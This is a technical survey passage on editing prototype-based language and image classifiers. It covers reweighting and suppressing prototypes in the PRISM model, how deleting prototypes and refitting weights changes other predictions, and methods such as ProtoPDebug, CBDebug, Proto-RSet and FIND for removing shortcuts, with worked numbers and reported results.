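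A model with this structure can perform nearly as well as a standard one. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, the largest PRISM model averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.89% for a standard model of the same design. With a different training collection, PRISM scored 2.35 points lower than the standard model.

### Reweighting prototypes for a task

In one experiment, Ley and colleagues tested whether changing the influence of prototypes could improve answers to multiple-choice questions. They froze PRISM and, for each task, trained a small add-on called a controller on the training questions and tested it on others. The controller adds a correction to the model's original score for each answer. This correction is a weighted sum of features from the active prototypes.

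For comparison, they trained similar controllers on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break an existing model's internal vectors into a small number of components. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | PRISM alone | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
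| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Mean | 40.58 | 43.30 | 40.90 |

The prototype controllers raised the mean by 2.72 points and the autoencoder controllers by 0.32. More than half of the prototype controllers' total gain came from ARC Easy, and their average gain on the other three tasks was 1.5 points. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so a 2-point gain there is ten questions. Ley and colleagues left two-answer tasks out of the mean because neither kind of controller improved them consistently. The comparison also somewhat favors the prototypes, which developed with the model over 10 billion tokens, while the autoencoder trained on 10 million.

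A person can read the corrections afterwards. In one question, an incandescent bulb's filament produces similar light to an LED bulb, but more of something else. Without the controller, PRISM chose "white light". The controller reduced the influence of a prototype about color and increased that of two about electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The researchers could then look up the training passages closest to those prototypes.

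This shows that changing the influence of prototypes can correct predictions and that people can trace the corrections. But an algorithm chose the changes using labelled answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could find them by reading the prototypes. The controllers also applied only to their own tasks, so the results don't show how the same changes would affect other text.

### Suppressing a group of prototypes

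PRISM can also adjust prototypes while it generates text. The user selects a group of prototypes and a strength α, and at each step the software adds α times the group's contribution to the next-token scores. An earlier description of the model, *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), presented this as a way to strengthen or weaken whole categories. For example, with a prompt about phishing attacks, boosting the science and technology prototypes led the model to write about browser security and encryption. The stored model stays the same, so the user can undo the change by setting α to zero.

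The size of α makes a big difference. Suppose an active prototype has a similarity of 0.2 and a score of 4 for a word, so it adds 0.8 to that word's total. Setting α to −1 subtracts 0.8, which cancels the contribution and lowers the word's odds relative to an unaffected word by a factor of about 2. Setting α to −5 subtracts 4, so the prototype now lowers the word's total by 3.2, and the odds fall by a factor of about 55. At −5, the edit pushes the model away from the pattern instead of making it behave as if it had never learned the pattern.

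Even a setting of −1 does more than cancel the selected group's contribution, because suppression uses the similarity to every prototype in the group, including those that aren't among the 32 active ones. Inactive prototypes contribute nothing to the output, so subtracting their scores pushes it in the opposite direction.

Ley and colleagues used a strength of −5 to reduce sexual content. They selected 86 of the 16,384 prototypes by a keyword search of the tokens each prototype favors. From prompts designed to elicit sexual content, they generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality. The average sexual-content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while quality hardly changed (1.010 against 1.003).

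With so many pairs, chance can't explain a fall of this size. The change in individual texts was less uniform:

| Score without suppression | Pairs | Scored 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 |
| 2 | 555 | 475 |

None of the 555 texts with the highest score kept it under suppression. However, the score rose from 0 in 2,060 pairs, or 12% of the texts that had no problem without suppression. The counts and the average together imply that a few dozen of the suppressed texts scored 2, all from pairs that had scored lower without suppression.

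Some of these score changes are probably random. A single different word early in a text can change everything after it, so two unsuppressed texts from the same prompt might get different scores. Chance would also make the improvement in the 555 worst cases look larger than it was, because the researchers selected them for their high scores, and a second text from the same prompt would often score lower even without suppression. Generating a second unsuppressed text for each prompt would have shown how much of the change was due to suppression.

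The quality score is a weak check for side effects. A score of 1 means a text is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing, and the average was already 1 without suppression. One text generated with suppression moved from a prompt about pornography to Japanese writing, then broke off and started an unrelated passage about the economy. It scored 1, the same as the version without suppression. In tests of other strengths, quality stayed level up to −5 and fell sharply at −20.

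The experiment also didn't include ordinary prompts, where unwanted effects would matter most. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search selected some prototypes that represent general language about gender or demographics. One, labeled "Explorations of gender and sexuality", favors words such as "woman", "girl" and "transgender". Suppressing it could distort a news report or a medical answer, and finding out how often would require testing on such texts.

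A comparison with a simple penalty on the same words would be useful too. Ley and colleagues say their method differs from a list of banned words because the strength of the push depends on how closely the context resembles each prototype. This is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much the dependence on context helps.

Suppression doesn't change the residual or the unselected prototypes, and both can still make the unwanted words more likely. The transformer also retains what it learned from the original training data. This may be part of why a push works better than a cancellation. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a related model with 8 billion parameters, in which users suppress named concepts instead of prototypes. According to Ley and colleagues, suppressing concepts reduced the rate of harmful outputs on a standard safety test from 80% to 29%.

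## How an edit changes predictions on other inputs

Suppressing prototypes in PRISM could affect many texts that nobody checked, and the same is true of editing a classifier with only ten prototypes. In a small classifier, though, simple arithmetic explains much of the effect. The evidence for a class on an input x is

z(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₖaₖ(x)

where aᵢ(x) is the similarity score and wᵢ the output weight for prototype i. Deleting a prototype removes one term from this sum. Refitting also changes the weights in the remaining terms, and fine-tuning changes the similarity scores as well. The reach of an edit therefore depends heavily on how much of the model the software retrains afterwards.

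### Deletion without retraining

If nothing else changes, deleting prototype j lowers the evidence for its class by wⱼaⱼ(x), so the inputs most similar to the prototype lose the most. With ProSeNet's score, exp(−d²), deleting a prototype with a weight of 2.1 removes about 0.77 units of evidence from an input at a distance of 1, 0.04 units at a distance of 2, and almost nothing at a distance of 3.

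The prediction changes only if this loss is larger than the winning class's lead. In a two-class model where the winning class leads by m, deleting one of its prototypes reverses the prediction for any input within a distance of

√(ln(wⱼ/m))

For a weight of 2.1, this distance is 0.86 if the lead is 1 and 1.74 if it is 0.1. The edit can therefore change predictions on borderline inputs some way from the prototype, which an editor who reads only the nearest neighbors wouldn't see.

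Training prototypes to differ from one another can reduce the number of inputs affected by deleting one. Ming, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, plotted the similarity scores between 100 ProSeNet prototypes and a set of test reviews. Without a diversity term in the loss, most prototypes had nearly the same pattern of scores across the reviews. Adding the term made the scores much sparser, so each prototype resembled fewer reviews. However, a deleted prototype is harder to replace if it had no near-duplicates.

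A prototype that few inputs match can have almost no effect on predictions. After training a model with 200 prototypes, *ProtoryNet* (2020) removed those that sentences rarely matched. Accuracy was still 91.8% with 14 prototypes left.

Cosine similarity falls much more slowly than ProSeNet's score and is still 0.5 at an angle of 60° and 0.17 at 80°. Deleting a prototype with a weight of 2.1 could reverse a prediction that has a lead of 0.1 even if the input is at an angle of 87° from the prototype, close to the 90° at which similarity is zero.

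Few texts are that far apart in practice. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) measured the cosine similarity between 2,168 real invoices. With SBERT, the average for a pair of invoices was between 0.28 and 0.50, depending on the text format. With DeBERTa, a transformer that wasn't trained specifically to compare sentences, it was at least 0.93. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a figure of about 0.99 for BERT when each sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors.

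The effect of an edit also depends on how much more similar the encoder rates related texts than unrelated ones. In one format, SBERT gave invoices from the same accounting category an average similarity of 0.48, and invoices from different categories 0.25. If one of these invoices were a prototype with a weight of 3, deleting it would remove about 1.4 units of evidence from a typical invoice in its own category and 0.7 from one in another category. With DeBERTa, the averages were 0.938 and 0.930, so the losses would be 2.81 and 2.79. The loss would then hardly depend on what an invoice was about, and every input would become less likely to be assigned to the prototype's class.

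These figures are relevant to any frozen encoder whose prototypes are real texts, although the invoices didn't come from a prototype classifier and reviews may be less alike. Adding the same labels, such as "Vendor Name" and "Price", to every invoice raised SBERT's average similarity from 0.28 to 0.50. Fault logs with a standard header might have the same problem, and removing the header before encoding could make edits more local.

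### Refitting the output weights

Refitting after an edit can change predictions even on inputs that don't resemble the deleted prototype. ProSeNet's pizza review is again an example. Its two listed prototypes, "good food but worst service" (similarity 0.69, weight 2.1) and "service is really slow" (similarity 0.30, weight 1.1), give 1.78 units of negative evidence. The review also praises the pizza, so if other prototypes give 0.9 units of positive evidence, the probability of "negative" is 0.71.

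Deleting the prototype "good food but worst service" leaves 0.33 units of negative evidence. The probability of the negative class falls to 0.36, so the prediction becomes positive. If refitting then raises the weight of "service is really slow" from 1.1 to 4.0, the negative evidence rises to 1.2 and the probability to 0.57, making the prediction negative again.

The new weight also applies to every other review. For example, the invented review "service is a little slow but the ramen is worth it" has a similarity of 0.9 to "service is really slow" and only 0.05 to the deleted prototype. Suppose it has 2 units of positive evidence and refitting doesn't change the positive weights.

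| Stage | Pizza review: negative evidence | Pizza review: probability of "negative" | Ramen review: negative evidence | Ramen review: probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.78 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After deletion | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| After refitting | 1.20 | 0.57 | 3.60 | 0.83 |

The deletion hardly affected the ramen review, but refitting reversed its prediction. The prototype "service is really slow" used to give this review 0.99 units of negative evidence and now gives it 3.6. An editor who checked only the neighbors of the deleted prototype would have missed this error.

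Refitting could also restore the pizza review's prediction by weakening the positive prototypes. Cutting the review's positive evidence from 0.9 to 0.03 would give the same probability of 0.57. The side effects would then be changes in the predictions for happy customers' reviews that depend on those prototypes.

A real refit uses the whole training set. If many training reviews resembled the ramen review, raising the weight to 4.0 would cause many errors, so refitting would produce a lower value. The risk of such errors is greater for kinds of input that are rare in the training data.

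The quadratic approximation that Donnelly and colleagues use for Proto-RSet leads to a more general rule. Imagine using a linear regression to predict the deleted prototype's similarity scores from those of the remaining prototypes. If the regression gives prototype i a coefficient of βᵢ, refitting adds about wⱼβᵢ to that prototype's weight. In a two-class model, where each weight now means a prototype's net effect on one class's lead over the other, the lead changes by approximately

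−wⱼ [aⱼ(x) − Σβᵢaᵢ(x)]

The part in brackets is the regression's error for input x. If the regression correctly predicts the deleted prototype's score from the other prototypes' scores, the edit doesn't change the model's output for that input. In the pizza example, raising the weight by 2.9 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.38. For the ramen review, the regression predicts a similarity of 1.24 to the deleted prototype, but the true value is 0.05, so the error is 1.19. Multiplying this error by 2.1 gives the extra 2.5 units of negative evidence in the table.

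The rule assumes a small penalty on the weights and can be inaccurate for large edits, but it helps identify the inputs most at risk. Suppose slow service and rude staff usually occur together in the training reviews. After someone deletes the prototype about rude staff, refitting can safely shift its weight to the one about slow service, as long as new reviews follow the same pattern. Reviews of a restaurant with slow but friendly service break the pattern and would get too much negative evidence.

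The regression also weights each training input by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of the two classes. The weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the first input counts about 25 times as much as the second. Refitting therefore puts the most weight on preserving the model's output for borderline training inputs, and the evidence for confidently classified ones can change more.

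### Compensation in published models

Published explanations from iProto-Trex show weights shifting in this way. Friedrich and colleagues list the top three prototypes for a complaint about staff with limited knowledge before and after replacing the most influential one with "They offer a bad service."

| Prototype | Similarity | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff treat customers as a bother, replaced by "They offer a bad service." | 0.58 → 0.50 | 6.95 → 3.25 | 4.01 → 1.63 |
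| Restaurant seated customers 30 minutes late | 0.38 (unchanged) | 2.61 → 4.17 | 1.00 → 1.58 |
| Rude and incompetent staff | 0.36 (unchanged) | 2.02 → 3.01 | 0.73 → 1.08 |

The encoder is frozen, so the two unedited prototypes contribute more only because their weights rose, by 60% and 49%. On this complaint, these increases offset 0.93 of the 2.38 units lost through the replacement. A review with a similarity of 0.9 to the late-seating prototype would now get 3.75 units of negative evidence from it instead of 2.35, whether or not the review mentioned the staff's attitude.

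This is only one complaint, and other edits may have contributed to the new weights, so the example illustrates compensation well but doesn't show how much of the change came from the replacement.

Shortening prototypes can have a similar effect. When pruning and retraining removed the "Oliver Rocks!" prototype from one review's top four, the weight of a prototype praising delicious food rose from 3.04 to 5.02, although pruning had not changed its text. Two others rose from 1.21 to 2.10 and from 1.16 to 2.13. Together, these gains cover most of what "Oliver Rocks!" used to contribute. The pruning shortened eight prototypes at once, so the changes can't be traced to any one of them.

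The bird classifier of Donnelly and colleagues is a cleaner example, because the user removed only one prototype and the weight of another roughly doubled. By the regression rule, a large shift like this depends on how the two prototypes' scores vary together across the training images, which may not match how alike the prototypes look to a person. Comparing similarity scores is therefore a better way to predict where the weight will go than looking at the prototypes side by side.

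When prototypes are removed, adjusting the remaining weights to compensate is often desirable because it preserves accuracy. In a user study of Proto-RSet, which makes this adjustment, participants removed an average of 81 prototypes from a model with 1,509. Validation accuracy fell by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points when the weights of those prototypes were set to zero and nothing else changed. The adjustment probably corrected most of the predictions that deletion alone would have made wrong, but these averages don't show whether it also caused new errors on other inputs.

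### Removing each review's top prototype

Friedrich and colleagues also tested how much predictions depend on the prototypes in their explanations. For each film review in a test set, they removed the top prototype in its explanation. They then measured the loss of balanced accuracy, a metric on which guessing would score 50%. They did this for both the original models and interactively edited versions.

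| Model | Accuracy with all prototypes (%) | Accuracy without each review's top prototype (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05 | 69.66 |
| SBERT, edited | 80.24 | 70.76 |
| GPT-2 | 84.57 | 49.91 |
| GPT-2, edited | 84.80 | 55.74 |

These large losses support the researchers' conclusion that the displayed prototypes influence the predictions. The accuracies also limit how many predictions could have changed. With two classes, every changed prediction either corrects an error or creates one. For GPT-2, errors rose by 34.66 points, and at most the 15.43 points of existing errors could have been corrected. The removals therefore changed between 35% and 66% of predictions, counting the classes equally. For SBERT, the range is 10% to 50%.

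GPT-2's loss may be larger because its individual prototypes contribute more. In an example from its Yelp model, the top three prototypes contribute 7.37, 6.80 and 5.03 units, while the top three in SBERT's explanation of the same review contribute 4.20, 2.55 and 1.10. Removing one large contribution can easily reverse the prediction if the rival class also has a large total.

Differences in how prototypes were removed may explain why the film-review result differs from the Yelp experiment, where removing an influential prototype and refitting hardly changed SBERT's accuracy. The film-review test removed a different prototype for each review, normally one that supported the predicted class, and did not refit the other weights. The Yelp experiment removed the same negative prototype for every review. Before refitting, this could only help the classification of positive reviews, and refitting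 could then repair much of the damage to negative ones. The datasets also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of refitting.

An extreme example shows how both results can occur in the same model. Suppose each of two classes has five prototypes with a weight of 10, and every review has a similarity of 0.50 to each prototype of its own class and 0.42 to each prototype of the other class. The correct class then gets 25 units of evidence and the wrong class gets 21, so every prediction is right. Removing one prototype of the correct class for each review reduces the 25 units to 20, and every prediction becomes wrong.

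Suppose instead that someone permanently deletes one negative prototype, and refitting raises the weights of the other four from 10 to 12.5. Negative reviews again get 4 × 12.5 × 0.50 = 25 units of negative evidence, and positive reviews again get 4 × 12.5 × 0.42 = 21, so no prediction changes. Real similarity scores are less uniform, so refitting rarely compensates this exactly. It can also fail badly, as it did when Donnelly and colleagues forced the removal of a skin-lesion prototype that the model needed.

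On Yelp, the error rate rose only slightly, from 6.36% before the removal to 6.39% after refitting, but the edit could have changed anywhere from 0.03% to 12.75% of predictions. The share would be 0.03% if the edit corrected none of the old errors, and 12.75% if it corrected all of them and created a new set.

In a related test, *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) sets the output weights of a chosen percentage of the most similar prototypes to zero and measures how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. Measuring confidence reveals changes too small to reverse a prediction. However, the most similar prototype isn't always the most influential. In the SBERT example above, the prototype with the highest similarity (0.90) contributed 1.10 units, while "Oliver Rocks!" had a similarity of 0.52 and contributed 4.20. Removing only the most similar prototype would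 have left "Oliver Rocks!", the main reason for the prediction, in place.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Fine-tuning can change every term in the sum. If a prime marks the values after training, the change in evidence is

Σ [wᵢ′aᵢ′(x) − wᵢaᵢ(x)]

Changing the encoder can change the prediction for an input that doesn't resemble the edited prototype or any prototype whose weight changed, because the input's own vector can move. In ProSeNet, adjusting the embedding of "slow" can move the vector of every review that contains the word. Adjusting the recurrent network can also move the vectors of reviews that share no words with the edited prototype, since the same network encodes every review.

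The effect of a given change in distance depends on how far the input was from the prototype before the edit. With ProSeNet's score, increasing the distance from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the similarity from 0.61 to 0.44, which removes about 0.35 units of evidence at a weight of 2.1. Increasing the distance from 2.0 to 2.2 removes only 0.02 units at the same weight. The score changes fastest at a distance of about 0.7, so inputs that moderately resemble a prototype are the most sensitive to small changes in distance.

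Small changes can also add up. If fine-tuning raises a review's similarity to ten negative prototypes by 0.05 each, and each has a weight of 2, the review gains one unit of negative evidence. None of these changes would look important in an explanation that lists only two or three prototypes.

Overall accuracy again limits how many predictions could have changed. ProSeNet was about 95.5% accurate on Yelp reviews, and accuracy rose by 0.1 points after Ming and colleagues edited 18 prototypes and fine-tuned the model. If the edited model started at about that average, its error rate fell from 4.5% to 4.4%, so between 0.1% and 8.9% of predictions changed, or roughly 21 to 1,900 reviews in the test set. At least 91% of predictions stayed the same, which is reassuring for reviews like those in the test set. It is much less reassuring for unusual reviews, because a test set contains few of them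 and errors on them hardly affect the average.

### Effects in deeper networks

Even without retraining, an edit can change predictions it was not meant to change if later parts of the network process the prototypes' output. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* notes that relabelling one concept on a prototype may change predictions for other concepts, because the concepts depend on shared prototypes. A user who corrects the label for one concept could therefore change a correct prediction for another.

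Yordanov and colleagues trained a version of the Prototype Transformer, a language model, with 12 layers and 32 prototypes in each. They then disrupted individual prototypes and measured the probability of the word "women" in test sentences. Disrupting a prototype that represented female terms lowered the probability by up to 16.60%. Disrupting one that partly represented male terms raised it by up to 16.95%, even though they had not edited the female prototype. Disrupting a gender-neutral prototype had a negligible effect.

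The model's design suggests an explanation. In ProSeNet, an input's similarity to one prototype doesn't depend on the others. In the Prototype Transformer, a softmax divides each word's information among the prototypes in a layer, so the shares add up to 1. If disrupting the male prototype reduces its share of a word's information, the other prototypes receive more. Later layers could then strengthen or weaken the effect.

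Yordanov and colleagues describe the edits as highly surgical because perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average, mostly changed by less than 1%. But an edit can strongly affect particular words while barely changing this average. In one set of tests, blocking prototypes associated with "women" lowered the word's probability by up to 16.60%, while perplexity never rose by more than 0.29%.

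## Removing an unwanted pattern and keeping it out

An edit can change more predictions than the user intended. An edit meant to remove a shortcut can also change too few. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. *RAZOR* (2024), which reduces bias by rewriting text, gives examples of a sentiment classifier that misclassifies sentences because they contain "Spielberg" or "New York Subway". *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted single words in Yelp reviews. In a sample of 100 test reviews, these words pushed BERT toward the top rating and away from the bottom one, and the effect shrank as the link between word and rating weakened.

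In the earlier example, a complaint's neighbors are all reviews of one unpopular restaurant chain. If the classifier is responding to the chain's name, the obvious edit is to delete that prototype, but the shortcut can remain in three ways.

### How a shortcut survives deletion

Another prototype may respond to the same pattern. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet, with two prototypes per species, on bird photographs to which they had added colored squares. For one species, both prototypes learned the square. ProtoPNet's training doesn't require a species' prototypes to differ. ProSeNet has a diversity term to encourage this, but two prototype complaints about different things can satisfy it even if both mention the chain.

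Keeping the prototypes apart doesn't solve the problem either. When Bontempelli and colleagues added a diversity term, one prototype learned the square and the other learned something useless. The square was enough to predict the species, so learning another useful feature would have done little to reduce the training loss. Deleting the first prototype and refitting would then leave the classifier without a useful prototype.

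Refitting can also shift weight to a substitute. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) worked with an image classifier that scores each picture against a list of concepts written in words. Its top concepts included "beach" and "lake" for waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After they removed background concepts like these and retrained only the output weights, "water" and "bamboo" were among the top concepts instead. Here, compensation restores the fault that the user wanted to remove.

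Second, fine-tuning can learn the shortcut again. If 90% of the chain's training reviews are negative, the name is still a good predictor, and using it still lowers the training loss. In ProtoPNet, a remaining prototype can move onto the pattern, where the next inspection would find it. ProSeNet's prototype texts stay fixed during fine-tuning, so the shortcut can't come back as a new text. But fine-tuning can move the representations of reviews that mention the chain closer to a prototype complaint that doesn't mention it. The classifier would then still treat the name as evidence of a negative review, but the list of prototypes wouldn't show this.

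Finally, the encoder may already mix the chain's name into every review's vector. Suppose a happy customer's review is at a distance of 1.5 from a complaint prototype with a weight of 2, which adds 0.21 units of negative evidence. If adding the chain's name to the review reduces the distance to 0.8, the negative evidence rises to 1.05 units. The complaint never mentions the chain, and deleting the chain's own prototype changes neither distance. Refitting could lower the complaint's weight, but that would also reduce the negative evidence it gives genuine complaints.

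### Forbidden and valid examples

ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues built for ProtoPNet, is the most complete attempt to stop a removed pattern from coming back. It stores examples of what the bad prototype responded to and penalizes every prototype of the class for resembling them, rather than deleting the bad prototype.

The user looks at each prototype alongside the five or ten training images that match it best, with the matching area highlighted. If the area shows something irrelevant, the software cuts out the area, encodes it and adds it to a set of forbidden examples for one class or all classes. If the area shows something particularly useful, the user can add it to a set of valid examples. The software then retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the user finds no more faults.

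Retraining adds two terms to ProtoPNet's ordinary loss:

L_forget = (1/v) Σ_y max over p in P_y and f in F_y of act(p, f)

L_remember = −(1/v) Σ_y min over p in P_y and u in V_y of act(p, u)

Here v is the number of classes, P_y is the set of prototypes for class y, and F_y and V_y are its forbidden and valid examples. The function act is ProtoPNet's similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a constant that the researchers set to 10⁻⁸. The score is then about 18.4 at a distance of 0, 4.6 at 0.1 and 0.69 at 1.

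For each class, the forgetting term penalizes the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden example. Once training has pushed that pair apart, the term acts on the next closest pair. The researchers gave the term a weight of 100 in their bird experiments, so with five species, a single prototype at a distance of 1 from a forbidden example adds about 14 to the loss. Guessing evenly among five species gives a cross-entropy of only 1.6, so the model can't make up for using the shortcut by predicting the labels better.

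The remembering term is less well designed. It rewards raising the score of the weakest match in each class, so it pulls every prototype toward every valid example. Suppose a class has two valid examples a distance of 2 apart and two prototypes, each matching a different example exactly. The weakest match scores 0.22. Moving both prototypes to the halfway point would raise that score to 0.69, which improves the term's value even though neither prototype would then match a valid example exactly. Requiring only one good match per valid example would avoid this. The researchers set the term's weight to 0.01 or zero, which probably kept the problem small.

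### Squares, backgrounds and X-rays

The test with planted patterns used five bird species. Every training image of three of the species had a colored square, in a different color for each species, and the test images had no squares. Bontempelli and colleagues scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Ordinary ProtoPNet scored much lower than the same network trained on images without squares. ProtoPDebug closed the gap with one forbidden example per square.

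The main competing method, IAIA-BL, needs a person to mark the irrelevant pixels in individual images. With three marked images, it did no better than ordinary ProtoPNet, and even with every training image marked, it didn't match the network trained on clean images. This strongly suggests that forbidding a pattern once can work better than marking it image by image. However, all the methods received their feedback at the start of training, so the test shows that ProtoPDebug can prevent a model from learning a known shortcut, but not whether it can remove one already learned. ProtoPDebug also sometimes relied on the water in the background, which nobody had forbidden.

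The second experiment did start from a faulty model. The researchers looked for species whose natural backgrounds misled the classifier, and debugged it on the five worst affected. In each round, ten new participants recruited online judged whether each highlighted area covered part of the bird or only background. They averaged six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. At least 80% of participants judged 19 of the 97 areas to be background in the first round, 6 of 74 after one round of corrections, and 3 of 78 after two.

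Average F1 for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and each species improved by between 0.01 and 0.26. After the first correction, one species' prototypes came to rely on the sea, a new shortcut that a single round of removal would have missed. The size of the gain is probably not typical, since the researchers used test images to choose the species with the most room to improve.

The third experiment was on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, forbidding obvious faults such as areas outside the body. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, taken from different collections than the training images. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over three rounds of corrections. If F1 is the average over both classes, as in the planted test, a model that called every image positive would score 0.26 and a coin flip would score about 0.49. In that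 case, the corrections stopped the model from overpredicting COVID-19 but left it only a little better than guessing.

The remembering term was tested only on the X-rays. Without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 after the second round of corrections, and 0.40 instead of 0.54 after the third. The paper does not report how much these scores vary between runs.

### Changing the training data instead

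Enouen and Galhotra later compared ProtoPDebug with their own method, CBDebug, on PIP-Net, another image classifier with prototypes. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds on backgrounds that usually match their habitat. They reported average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, where relying on the background gives the wrong answer. Six people chose which prototypes to remove.

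| Method | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | MetaShift, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Removal only | 92.6 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 92.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5 | 71.6 | 52.4 |
| CBDebug | 93.7 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Removal helped a little, and retraining on the same data seems to have undone part of the gain, though the difference is within the variation between sessions. ProtoPDebug did not help the worst group. This suggests that the forgetting term works less reliably than it appeared to in the original experiments. It doesn't contradict the earlier bird results, because those came from a different network with two prototypes per species, whereas PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 in all. The comparison comes from the designers of a competing method, so an independent one would be useful.

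CBDebug changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It uses the similarity scores of the removed prototypes to estimate how strongly each training example shows the unwanted pattern. It then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real data from a copy with shuffled labels, in which the pattern and the label are unrelated. If η is the classifier's probability that an example came from the shuffled copy, the example gets a weight of

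u = η / (1 − η)

The same idea would work for the restaurant chain. Suppose half of all training reviews are negative, but 90 of the chain's 100 reviews are negative. Shuffling the labels would give the chain about 50 negative and 50 positive reviews. Each of its 10 positive reviews gets a weight of 5, and each of its 90 negative reviews gets a weight of about 0.56. Each group then has a total weight of 50, so the chain's name no longer helps the model predict the label.

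The weakness is that 10 reviews now count as much as 50, so anything odd about them has five times the effect. CBDebug partly addresses this by creating new examples in which the unwanted pattern contradicts the usual link, such as by pasting bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water. Someone editing a text classifier could add the chain's name to happy reviews of other restaurants. With both steps, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was still 14 points below the average.

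### Laypeople and 1,509 prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether laypeople could remove a shortcut from a much larger model. They added a colored square to every training image of 100 bird species, using a different color for each species, and left the images of another 100 species unchanged. They then chose a model that had overfitted to the squares. It had 1,509 prototypes, and they judged 27 of them clearly confounded, meaning that the prototype and its closest matches all focused on a square.

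Participants recruited online used Proto-RSet to try to remove all 27 prototypes that focused entirely on a square. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes that came from images without squares. The other 31 took an average of 33.6 minutes, or 1.3 seconds per prototype if they looked at every one. Only four earned the bonus for finding all 27 within half an hour.

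These 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each, so on average at least 53 were not among the 27 clear cases. Given the rule for rejecting submissions, nearly all of the extra prototypes must have come from images that contained a square, so some may have depended partly on the square. Others were probably harmless. Accuracy on images without squares fell by an average of only 0.5 points, so removing too many prototypes did little damage in a model this large. A text classifier with ten prototypes could lose far fewer before its accuracy suffered.

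With the same removals, ProtoPDebug raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, but the standard deviation was 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. It repaired some models well and badly damaged others. For one participant who had found all 27 clear cases, ProtoPDebug's model still had 21 prototypes that focused mainly on a square. Proto-RSet's model had seven, all of which the participant had failed to mark.

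Proto-RSet clearly removes what users ask it to remove, but it's harder to say whether this improved the bird classifier. Accuracy didn't rise on images without squares, probably because a prototype that responds to an orange square does little when there is no square. The prototype would do harm when an orange square appeared next to a different species, but the study doesn't report a test of this. The result also fits the concern that a strong shortcut leaves the other prototypes poorly trained. Because Proto-RSet changes only the output weights, it can't learn the features that the squares had made unnecessary.

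### Disabling features in text classifiers

No published study seems to have removed a shortcut by editing text prototypes and then tested the classifier on data without the shortcut. The nearest evidence is from *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), which let people disable the learned features of text classifiers. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, and each had 30 features. A word cloud for each feature showed the phrases that activated it most.

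Ten crowd workers looked at each feature's word cloud and chose the class it suggested. If the majority didn't pick the class the model used the feature for, the software disabled the feature. It then refitted the output weights on the original data and left the rest of the network frozen. This is very similar to deleting prototypes and refitting, except that the components are learned features rather than stored examples.

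In the clearest test, the classifier had to tell Christian from atheist posts in an online newsgroup. It had learned to recognize atheist posts partly by people's names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers led to the removal of about 14 of the 30 features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then tested the classifier on new posts and on web pages about religion, where those names were no help. They did the same with a classifier trained on reviews of clothing, which had no obvious shortcut. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes:

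| Training data | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages on religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The gain held on data without the shortcut and was large where the shortcut was strong. The classifier got slightly worse on the data it was trained for, as it should when it stops using a pattern that works there, so someone who judged the edit by ordinary test accuracy would have rejected it.

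The experiments on gender bias were less consistent. One classifier predicted from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how far the error rates for men and women differed from the overall rate. Disabling features cut this gap from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives, while F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

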